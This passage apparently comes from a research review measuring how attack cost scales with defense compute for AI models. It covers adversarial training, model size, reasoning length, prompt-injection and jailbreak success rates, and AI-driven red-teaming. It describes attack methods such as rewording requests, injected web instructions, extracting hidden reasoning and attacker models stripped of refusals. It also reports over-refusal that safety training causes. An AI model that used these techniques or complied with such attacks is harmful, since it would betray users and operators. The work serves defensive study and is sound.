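Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that the main weakness of current methods is that they train a model to resist perturbations of the prompts in its training set, which contains only a small sample of natural requests. The model may then refuse an elaborate, optimized attack but comply when someone rewords or translates the request. Measured robustness to the attack used in training could keep rising while the effort required for the attacker's easiest option barely changed.

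Their remedy is to generate more varied training prompts. For each type of harmful response, a second language model proposes 1,000 prompts that could plausibly lead to it, and the 16 most effective go into the training set. They combine these prompts with internal disturbances like those in latent training, and report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. Producing the final set of 1,600 prompts required about 100,000 candidates, and the target model had to answer each one before a judge scored it. Here too, much of the defender's effort goes into finding the attacks. The main experiments gave each trained model the same number of updates, so they compare methods fairly but don't show how the effort needed for an attack grows with the effort put into defense.

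*From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) reports effort on both sides of a form of self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. For models with about 7 billion parameters, each round took 12 GPU-hours on H800 chips, and all four rounds took 48. In evaluation, the trained attacker needed an average of between 6.4 and 14.8 attempts to get its first success.

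Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and performance leveled off around the fourth. This could mean that each added round of training raised the effort needed for an attack by less, but because the attacker was also learning, it could instead mean that both sides were improving at the same pace. Testing each round's defender against the same attacker and recording the number of attempts needed would help distinguish the two.

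Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute needed to attack generative models and found that extra safety training raised it for two kinds of attack and lowered it for the gradient attack. They compared one model before the extra training with one after it, so their result also gives a change in attack compute but not a slope. It does suggest that, for a generative model, the slope may be positive for some attacks and negative for others.

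### Layered safeguards

Adversarial training is only one of the defenses developers use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes major AI companies as converging on layered safeguards in the model, in the application around it and in the monitoring of its use. An attacker may have to get the same input past a filter and the model's own training, and then get the answer past another filter.

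Howe and colleagues did not measure slopes for such combinations, but they did try a simple filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Across 21 examples, the beam attack raised the highest improbability score within the text in only two and the average score in nine. Ordinary inputs varied so much that any cutoff would have blocked many ordinary inputs or missed many attacks. They thought the filter might be useful alongside other defenses, but not alone.

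The logit law gives a rough estimate of what a second layer could add. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of getting past each of two layers, the chances are independent, and a = 1 for both. The attack then has a 0.04% chance of getting past both. To bring that back up to 2%, the attacker needs a 14% chance against each layer, which takes about eight times as much compute.

The effect on the slope is smaller. If success is rare at each layer and the defender increases spending on both in the same proportion, the combined slope is

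s = (c₁ + c₂)/(a₁ + a₂),

which always lies between the slopes of the separate layers. Two layers with slopes of 0.4 and 0.8 can make an attack far more expensive than either would alone, but they can't produce a slope above 1.

Assuming that the layers fail independently favors the defender. An attacker who has the weights of both the filter and the model can search for text that defeats both at once, and an attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt can work on one layer at a time. Stricter filters also block more ordinary users, a drawback that FLOPs don't measure.

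## Do larger models tilt the balance toward the defender?

At every model size that Howe and colleagues tested, attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute. But for the same defense compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues beyond their largest classifier, which had 11.6 billion parameters, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

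A formula helps to show what would have to stay true. Suppose the compute A needed for an attack is

A = c·N^g·D^s,

where N is the model's size, D is the defense compute, s is the offense–defense slope and g describes how much size adds to the attacker's work. If developers spend the same share of pretraining compute on defense at every size, and pretraining compute is proportional to N, then D is also proportional to N. The ratio A/D grows as N^(g+s−1), so it rises only if g is greater than 1 − s.

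When larger models are no harder to fool, counting in FLOPs still gives g = 1 − s. So at a constant share of pretraining, size helps the defender only if larger models also take more steps to break after the same number of training rounds.

The trend could also fail for reasons outside the formula. An attacker with only chat access pays the provider's price per query, which need not rise with the model's size, and one who prepares attacks on a small surrogate avoids most of the large model's compute. Larger models may also fail to generalize to new attacks, as they did when the attacker's text came at the beginning of the input. Howe and colleagues also note that larger models are more attractive targets because they are more capable.

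### How defense costs grew with size

In October 2026, Canale tested the trend on data published by Howe and colleagues, using a preregistered method and decision rules. The data covered eight sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, but not the two largest. For each training run, Canale looked for the defense compute at which a 128-step gradient attack first succeeded no more than 10% of the time. The success rate had to stay that low at the next tested checkpoint, and accuracy on ordinary inputs had to stay within two points of its starting value.

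Howe and colleagues had tested a checkpoint only every few rounds, so each run gives a range for this cost: more than at the last checkpoint above 10%, and no more than at the first one below it. Canale fitted

ln B = a + α·ln N + error,

where B is the defense compute, by choosing the values that made the observed ranges most likely. Statisticians call this an interval-censored fit.

On the Spam task, α was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to N, so defense compute fell as a share of it, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

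| Task | Exponent α (95% interval) | Defense compute for a model 10× as large |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 4.0× |
| IMDB | 0.35 (0.15–0.54) | 2.2× |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 (0.24–0.55) | 2.5× |
| WordLength | 0.49 (0.19–0.78) | 3.1× |

Canale classed the WordLength result as undetermined because its interval, after correction for running eight analyses, reached 0.93. The Spam result held up well when details of the analysis changed. The exponent was 0.58 with a target of 5% and 0.47 with a target of 20%. Leaving out any one model size gave an exponent between 0.55 and 0.66.

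The result depends much more on the kind of training. After training on the random attack, the gradient attack's lowest success rate ranged from 15% to 35% across tasks, so there was no exponent to estimate.

### The effect of the training schedule

The main weakness of the Spam result is the training schedule, which spread the same increase in attack steps over 60 rounds for the smallest model but only five for the largest. If this schedule inflated the compute needed to defend small models, as Canale suspects, the true exponent is above 0.60.

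By Canale's fit, the number of training examples needed to reach the target fell as N^−0.42, so the smallest model needed about 12 times as many rounds as the largest. The smallest model's schedule was also 12 times as long, which is some reason for concern. If robustness depended mainly on how far a model had got through its schedule, because stronger attacks come later, the smallest and largest models would show this same gap even if size made no difference.

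The four smallest models allow a partial check because they all had the same 60-round schedule. If only progress through the schedule mattered, they would all reach the target in the same round, and defense compute would grow in proportion to N, giving an exponent of 1. Canale's estimate for these four models is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which just excludes 1. Larger size seems to have helped, at least up to about 124 million parameters, but the interval is too wide to show how much.

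The exponent may also rise with model size. When Canale allowed the fitted line to curve, it curved upward, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). This could happen if the resources needed for defense have several parts that grow at different rates. Suppose that for a small model, 99% of those resources grow as N^0.4 and the other 1% as N^1.2. The faster-growing part would be hard to notice in small models, but it would become the larger part once models were about 300 times as large. A line fitted to small models would then underestimate the resources needed to defend large ones.

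### How far off is parity?

Canale's exponent also implies how attack and defense costs compare as models grow. This is a deduction, not a measurement. An attack with a fixed number of steps takes compute roughly proportional to N, because every step runs the target model. The ratio of attack compute to defense compute then grows as

N / N^0.60 = N^0.40,

or about tenfold over the range of sizes in the data. In the formula above, this means that g is 1 − 0.6s, which is more than the 1 − s that comes from counting in FLOPs. But the deduction is no independent confirmation of Howe and colleagues' trend. It uses their data, and it is the falling share of pretraining in another form, since pretraining compute is proportional to N too.

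The schedule shows roughly how far the ratio still has to rise. In its first round, the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on attacks against 200 emails, at about 19 steps each. That is as much searching as 30 full attacks of 128 steps, and all five rounds together equal 325. At a 10% success rate, an attacker needs about ten attacks for each success. The whole defense therefore took between 3 and 33 times as much compute as one success, depending on the round in which the model reached the target.

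If the ratio kept rising as N^0.40, one success would take as much compute as the whole defense for a model 16 to 6,000 times as large, or 40 billion to 16 trillion parameters. That range is so wide that the data give little indication of how large models would have to be to reach this point. Nothing would change suddenly there, since the developer spends compute on the defense only once, while attackers must spend it for every success.

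The estimate also conflicts with an example from Howe and colleagues, in which defending a spam classifier took only ten times as much compute as attacking one email. Even one round of their training involves at least 1,600 attack steps, more than 12 times as many as the longest attack they ran, so their defense figure of 0.001% of pretraining compute is probably too low.

### Image classifiers and their ceiling

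Researchers had already asked whether more compute would make image classifiers robust. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cat and ship. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which is usually hard to see. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the model still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best published robust accuracy rose from 44% to 71% in about six years.

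Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models to find out how much further compute could take this. They divided the runs into 19 ranges by training compute, took the best model in each, and found that robust accuracy grew as

(training FLOPs)^0.01.

Ten times as much compute would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%. An attempt to reproduce a published recipe that had reached 63.58% got only 59.92%. By the same formula, making up the difference would take nearly 400 times as much compute, a larger increase than the whole range tested. Unidentified details of the training evidently mattered more than scale.

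Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, got further by modeling the amount and quality of training data as well. They trained models with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss, a measure of error, as

loss = a/N^p + b/M^q + E,

where M is the number of training images and E is the error that remains however large N and M become. Better images lowered E.

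The fit showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A model with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with no more compute, beat it by about a percentage point. Bartoldson and colleagues then used a larger budget to set a new record of 73.71%.

Their formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their best model had used a little over 10^21 FLOPs.

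Part of this ceiling comes from the test. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's best model. They judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or made it look like something else. If people could label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three raters from the research team are a small and not very independent sample, but some of the remaining error clearly comes from the attack rules rather than the models.

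Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the field's main leaderboard reaches 75.28%, only about 1.5 percentage points above the 2024 record. It has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, plus a step that dampens small variations in its internal features.

Defending a model can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, a loss that a count of FLOPs leaves out. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models with undefended models of the same or similar architecture and found that the defended ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. Howe and colleagues' text classifiers lost little or no accuracy.

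Larger models seem to help the defender more when nobody optimizes the attack against the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averaged results over random disturbances, masks and corrupted images, and found that the attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, attack success would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend can't continue indefinitely. These attacks are also much weaker than AutoAttack, which uses the model's gradients.

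The image studies hold the attack fixed and measure how often it succeeds, so they give no offense–defense slope. But they show that a power law that holds at one target may not hold at a stricter one. Canale's target of 10% is about where image classifiers are expected to level off, and no amount of defense compute would push the rate below such a floor. Text classifiers have not shown such a floor so far. Howe and colleagues got the success rate below 5% at every model size.

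### Does size protect generative models?

The evidence for generative models is less consistent. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks better, possibly because of their safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that size helped more against the gradient attack than against template attacks.

Canale's survey of earlier work found mixed results on whether larger models are harder to attack. In one study of models from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, those trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew, while other models showed no trend. Another study found no relation between size and jailbreak resistance within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters; the training procedure and data mattered more than size. Larger models were easier to break with an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of bad behavior, because the attack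 needed fewer examples to work on them.

That last result suggests why capability alone may not protect a model. A model that learns better from the examples in its prompt is more useful, but it also learns better from an attacker's examples. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of deployed systems have also found little correlation between capability and robustness.

A cleaner test would give models of every size the same kind of safety training and measure how much each one needs. Canale did this in a pilot with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but tested unwanted answers rather than attacks. The compute needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05), while the compute needed to correct answers that expressed risky preferences, such as seeking power, grew as N^0.48. Both exponents rose with size, and curved fits put them at about 1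 for the largest model, where defense would no longer take a shrinking share of compute. The uncertainty was large, especially for false answers. Canale also tried jailbreaks while developing the pilot but dropped them before registering it. Canale found no earlier study that directly measured how the effort of meeting a fixed safety target grows with model size.

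## Does giving a model more time to reason make it costlier to attack?

Adversarial training and larger models both require more computation before release. A developer can also use more computation each time the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before giving a final answer, and the developer or user can adjust how much they write. The computation this takes is called inference-time compute. It makes models better at mathematics and programming, and it might also help them detect that an instruction comes from an attacker.

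In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes a model harder to attack, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. They only asked for more reasoning, without doing adversarial training for the tasks they studied or telling the models what kind of attack to expect.

### Reading the two-axis charts

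Most of the tasks were arithmetic or harder math problems, each with a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that passage and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. In another task, the model answered a question using a web page that contained injected instructions to output a particular word. It is unambiguous whether any of these attacks succeeded.

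The charts show reasoning compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and the attacker's effort on the vertical axis. Effort is the length of the prompt for an attack that fills the prompt with examples of the wrong behavior, and the number of attempts for an attack run by another language model. Colors show the attack success rate.

The line where the success rate crosses, say, 50% is again the attack-cost curve A(D), where D is now the amount of reasoning used for an answer. Zaremba and colleagues did not calculate slopes from these charts.

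On the tasks with a clear rule, the attacker's success rate fell toward zero along most rows as the model reasoned more. In a few rows it rose first, because models with very little reasoning failed to carry out the attacker's "times seven" instruction and slightly more reasoning let them follow it. More reasoning usually helped even against an attacker with access to the weights, who could directly set the model's internal representation of the text. With enough freedom, though, that attacker still succeeded often at every level of reasoning tested.

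The charts for the language-model attacker call for more caution. Their horizontal axis measures the defender's compute over a whole run, which ended at the first success or after 25 attempts. If the axis shows total compute across all attempts in a run, runs that succeeded early used less compute because they were shorter, and the attacker's success rate would appear to fall as compute rose even if extra reasoning didn't help the defender. The charts for the other attacks don't have this problem.

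### Clear rules and loopholes

More reasoning gave little protection against the same language-model attacker when the task was to refuse harmful requests. The attacker could reword each request in any way, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. They compare the model to a court judge, who applies a clear law more reliably when given more time but can't close a loophole in it. The attacker usually started by removing any sign of bad intent from the request, leaving a question about, for example, online privacy. The model's rules may allow an answer to that question, but the automated grader compared the answer with the original request and marked it as harmful. So some of these successes may be grading errors, though an answer the rules allow can still be useful to an attacker.

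Reasoning helped against jailbreaks that could not adapt. The team applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 forbidden requests and averaged the scores of the worst 10% of responses to each request. This average improved almost steadily as the model reasoned more.

### Forty red-teamers

OpenAI also had forty people try to get o1-preview to produce content that broke its rules on erotica, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm. They attacked the model at five levels of reasoning, in random order, without knowing which level they were testing. They worked until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the team recorded the average number of attempts per success. The team then tried each level's 20 prompts on the other four levels, so each level was tested with 80 prompts that had worked at other levels.

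| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attacks took about twice as many attempts to succeed at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. Levels 2 to 4 were practically the same, and with only 20 successes per level, chance could easily explain the differences among them. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of working, the 95% interval for the ratio between the top and bottom levels would run from about 1.1 to 3.9, so some increase is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The paper numbers the levels but doesn't report how much compute each one used, so the result can't be used to calculate an offense–defense slope.

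The success rate of transferred prompts fell more steadily, although most of the fall came by level 3. The comparison also exaggerates any real difference between levels, because the prompts tested at the lowest level had already worked against the model at higher levels, and those tested at the highest level had worked against it at lower ones.

### Open models, and reasoning the attacker can read

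In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Their program cut a model off when it reached its budget and asked for the answer, and prompted it to continue if it tried to stop early.

The results were similar to OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the model's instructions stated clearly what it must not do. More reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them regardless of its reasoning budget.

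For QwQ-32B, the odds of a successful injection fell by a factor of 5.6 as the reasoning budget rose 160-fold. Wu and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the attack, so the slope is unknown. But if the logit law from Howe and colleagues' experiments applied here, the slope would exceed 1 only if increasing the attacker's effort tenfold multiplied the odds of success by less than about 2.2.

Both studies had so far judged only the final answer, which assumes the attacker never sees the reasoning. Many open models and some commercial ones show their reasoning. Wu and colleagues therefore counted the model as failing if its reasoning contained the forbidden content, even when the final answer was safe. By this measure, more reasoning made models less robust. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, resistance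 fell by 20 to 40 percent.

Their explanation uses the same formula as repeated attempts. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it at least once is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If the risk per token, p, is 0.0001, the total risk is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The total can't fall as a given chain of reasoning gets longer, but it keeps rising toward 100% only if p stays above zero. If the reasoning turns to refusal early, thousands more tokens might add almost no risk.

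Wu and colleagues caution that the practical harm depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who injects an instruction usually wants the model to act on it, so a mention in the reasoning achieves little, but an attacker who wants a secret key only needs to read it there. Harmful instructions in the reasoning may also be usable, even if the model refuses in its final answer.

Hiding the reasoning does not remove the problem entirely. Some models can use tools, such as a program that sends email, while they are still reasoning. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to injected commands fell from 100% with 100 reasoning tokens to about 87% with 8,000. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants extracted it at least ten times each from o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

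### What the model reasons about

An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a way to make o1-mini reason less than requested, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview mostly resisted. Providers can easily detect unusually short reasoning. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical ones. Some models had apparently got stuck in unproductive loops, although a stronger attack might also cause longer reasoning.

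Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which attackers surrounded a harmful request with long, harmless reasoning. The attack's success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to at least 80% with the longest chains. Longer reasoning evidently isn't enough to protect a model if the attacker influences what it reasons about.

*RAPO* (2026) measured how much of the reasoning was about safety. On one set of attacks, half of which succeeded, safety took up 27.9% of the reasoning before refusals and 15.7% before harmful answers. This share fell as attacks became more complex. But a model that is already going to refuse will write more about why, so the figures don't show that more thought about safety causes refusals.

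Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found evidence that a model's decision whether to refuse often comes before its reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether it would eventually refuse. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When they cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several answers from that point, the answers nearly always agreed.

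Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. For the rest, reasoning made three of the four models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and made the fourth more likely to refuse both. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point made no difference. All four were open models of moderate size, but the results fit the flat refusal rates that Wu and colleagues found.

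Training a model to reason more about safety can also make it refuse more harmless requests. After Ri and colleagues applied *RAPO*'s training method to Olmo-3-7B-Think, the model complied with 17.7% of harmful requests, down from 70.6%, but refused 49.9% of harmless ones, up from 21.2%. Judged by attack success rate alone, this would look like a large gain in robustness.

Extra reasoning seems more useful when a model has to work out what a request is for. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread the harmful purpose over several pieces of text that the model had to connect. One of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models responded safely 72% of the time with low reasoning effort and 91% with medium effort. High effort raised this only to 92%.

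### Reasoning works better on a robust model

OpenAI's weakest result on a task with clear answers involved images. The team gave a version of o1 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool image models. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%, where it leveled off.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. A model can follow the rule "ignore small disturbances" only if it still understands the disturbed input. If an altered picture of a bird looks to the model like a person swimming, further reasoning starts from the wrong description. Extra compute should therefore help more when the model has trained on inputs like the attacked ones, as it does in adversarial training.

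The team first compared three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a light form of it, and one had trained on attacks throughout. The attacker had the weights and tried to make each model misname an object's shape, color or texture. These were not reasoning models, so the team added compute by lengthening the prompt. The prompt included a correct description of the object, repeated up to five times, and told the model to trust it. The table shows the average number of attack steps before success.

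| Adversarial training | No sentence | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained by far the most, as the hypothesis predicts. When the attacker could make only smaller changes to the image, the lightly trained model also gained more, going from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. But the first sentence gives the model the correct answer as well as more text to process, and it accounts for most of the gain. Repeating it five times instead of once added only 24% to the heavily trained model's figure, which is close to the margin of error. The experiment is stronger evidence that robust models make better use of a helpful instruction than that compute itself protects them.

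The team's other tests used actual reasoning on the same 200 altered images that OpenAI used. Asking the models to describe the image before answering raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points without adversarial training, 9.5 points with the light form and 11 points with the heavy form. With only 200 images, the differences between these gains are too small to settle much. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 5 points (72 billion parameters) and 0.5 points (90 billion), which suggests that size doesn't substitute for adversarial training.

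The clearest support comes from InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning improved its accuracy substantially only after the team retrained its image-processing component to resist attacks. In one example, the retrained model mentioned a weevil's distinctive snout 28 times in its reasoning and identified the insect. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded it was absent and answered incorrectly.

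However, reasoning helped less in some retrained versions of InternVL that were already more accurate on attacked images before they reasoned. McDonald and colleagues think the retraining had already produced most of the possible improvement. Those versions also did worse on ordinary images. A developer who combines the two defenses may therefore do best to use just enough adversarial training to keep attacked inputs intelligible, and rely on reasoning for further robustness.

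It is less clear whether text models need adversarial training to benefit from reasoning. Reasoning helped o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks that used their weights, although neither model had adversarial training for those tasks. They may have needed less of it because most attacks on text leave the rest of the prompt readable, while an altered image can change the whole input.

### Thinking on and off in current models

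Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026, compares how often prompt injection succeeded with reasoning on and off. The attacks were adaptive, with up to 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use and 10 in the browser. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding, on / off | Computer use, on / off | Browser, on / off |
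|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |

Reasoning raised the number of attempts an attacker needed per success against Opus 4.8 from about 6 to 14 in coding, but lowered it from about 6 to 3 in the browser. It made little difference for Opus 5 in any setting. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that reasoning mostly helped the attacker against another model, Qwen-Flash. A simple injection succeeded in 33% of banking tasks with reasoning off and 66% with it on. The paper attributes this to reasoning making the model better at carrying out complex injected goals but not at recognizing them. These tests switch reasoning on or off instead of increasing it gradually, so they could miss a benefit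 that appears only with much longer reasoning.

The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 had a far larger effect, cutting the attack success rate in coding by a factor of about 13 with reasoning on. OpenAI likewise credits new training methods for the improvement in GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic also tested its probes, which inspect the results that tools return before the model acts on them. For Opus 4.8 in coding, reasoning alone reduced the attack success rate by a factor of 2.5, and the probes alone reduced it by a factor of 4.2. Together they reduced it by a factor of 8.3, close to the 10.5 expected if the two worked independently.

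### A bill for every query

A developer pays for adversarial training once per model but for reasoning on every query, including harmless ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Claude Opus 4.5* lists the price of that Anthropic model as $25 per million output tokens. At this price, 16,000 tokens of reasoning cost 40 cents, and 100 tokens cost a quarter of a cent. On a service with a million queries a day, increasing reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens per query would add almost $400,000 to the daily bill. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, that is about $4,000 per attack. The provider's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the proportions are the same.

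An attacker who pays by the token has to pay for the reasoning too. Suppose that k times as much reasoning multiplies the number of attempts needed by k^t. The attacker's bill then grows as

k × k^t = k^(1+t).

If reasoning gives no protection, t is zero but the attacker's bill still grows in proportion to k, so the offense–defense slope would be 1. As with larger models, this slope reflects only a higher price per query, so the number of attempts is a better measure of how much protection reasoning adds. Some attackers also avoid the higher price. A monthly subscription may cost the same however long the model reasons, and when an attacker hides instructions on a web page, the victim pays for the reasoning.

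Users also want reasoning for better answers, so a fair comparison would count toward security only the reasoning beyond what the task needs.

Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more reasoning only where the stakes are high. An agent might think briefly while reading a page and at length before sending money. This saves compute safely only if the attacker's text can't persuade the system that a dangerous step is routine. The full saving also isn't available with every model. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 only with reasoning switched on, so even the simplest harmless question can use some extra compute.

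## What happens when the attacker is a capable or specially trained AI?

An attacker can use a reasoning model too. When a language model writes the attacks, the effort required depends heavily on which model it is. Two attacker models with the same number of parameters use about the same number of FLOPs per token, but one may break a target within a few attempts while the other keeps failing. An effort curve measured with one attacker model can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if both use the same amount of compute.

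### The capability gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the choice of attacker matters by testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests. They used four attacks in which a language model writes prompts in ordinary language. Many models refuse to write such prompts, so the team first trained the refusals out of its attackers. Each attack had up to 25 attempts per request, and the team recorded the result of the best attack for each pair.

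They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The capability gap is

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

It is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target scores higher. For most targets, the log-odds of success rose roughly in a straight line with the gap:

logit(attack success rate) = k·δ + b.

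The median line across targets had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table shows this line's predictions for the strongest attacker in the study, which scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.9 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.9 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.7 | 2% |

Each time the gap falls by 1, the odds of success fall by a factor of e^1.73, or about 5.6. Panfilov and colleagues stopped at 25 attempts, but the logit law from Howe and colleagues' experiments gives a rough estimate of how many more attempts would make up for this drop. If the odds grow as the number of attempts to the power a, the attacker needs 5.6^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is 5.6 times as many if a = 1 and 32 times as many if a = 0.5.

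The same factor helps the attacker when a better model comes out. If the new model costs no more to run, attacks on systems already in use become several times cheaper, even though nobody has changed those systems or spent more. Comparing budgets over several years therefore understates how fast attackers gain, unless the comparison also counts improvements in the models they can use.

Attackers don't need a highly capable judge. When each of two attackers was tested with different judge models, success within 25 attempts stayed about the same. A better judge only helped to pick out the most promising prompt.

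General capability is only a rough measure of how well a model attacks or resists attack. More capable targets are often newer and may have had better safety training, which could explain part of the fall in success. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line. The line is also unreliable for very weak attackers. At a gap of −3.5 it predicts a success rate of 0.1%, but the team reports only that observed rates beyond that point were at most 20%.

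Training a model specifically to attack could have a larger effect. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model trained this way might do far better than expected from its general score. Researchers had already seen an extreme case of this in the board game Go.

### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a neural network to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker couldn't see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs. KataGo was far stronger at Go overall, so a curve like the one for language models would have predicted almost no wins for the attacker.

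Training the first attacker took 20 days on one V100 chip, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the attacker beat it by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped this attack, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that it needed 164 GPU-days of training to beat KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead, eight times as much as the first attacker's entire training. The new attacker's full training, which also prepared it to play against KataGo with look-ahead, took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated this as 14% of KataGo's training compute, while Tseng and colleagues estimated 10% because they used a higher estimate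 of KataGo's compute.

KataGo's look-ahead search resembles a language model's reasoning in that it uses extra compute before each move. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. Raising it from 4,096 visits to 10 million reduced the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%, so each tenfold increase cut the attacker's odds of winning by a factor of only about 2.2. At 10 million visits, KataGo could take more than an hour per move.

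This training compute was used to find the weakness, and exploiting it afterward can take far less effort. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, learned its method and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. However, when the attacker played two other superhuman programs without further training, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games.

### Repeated rounds of defense

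After the first results came out, KataGo's developer set a small share of the program's practice games to start from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against a defended version, and it began winning again, taking 47% of games. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo and built a version of their own through nine rounds of attack and defense.

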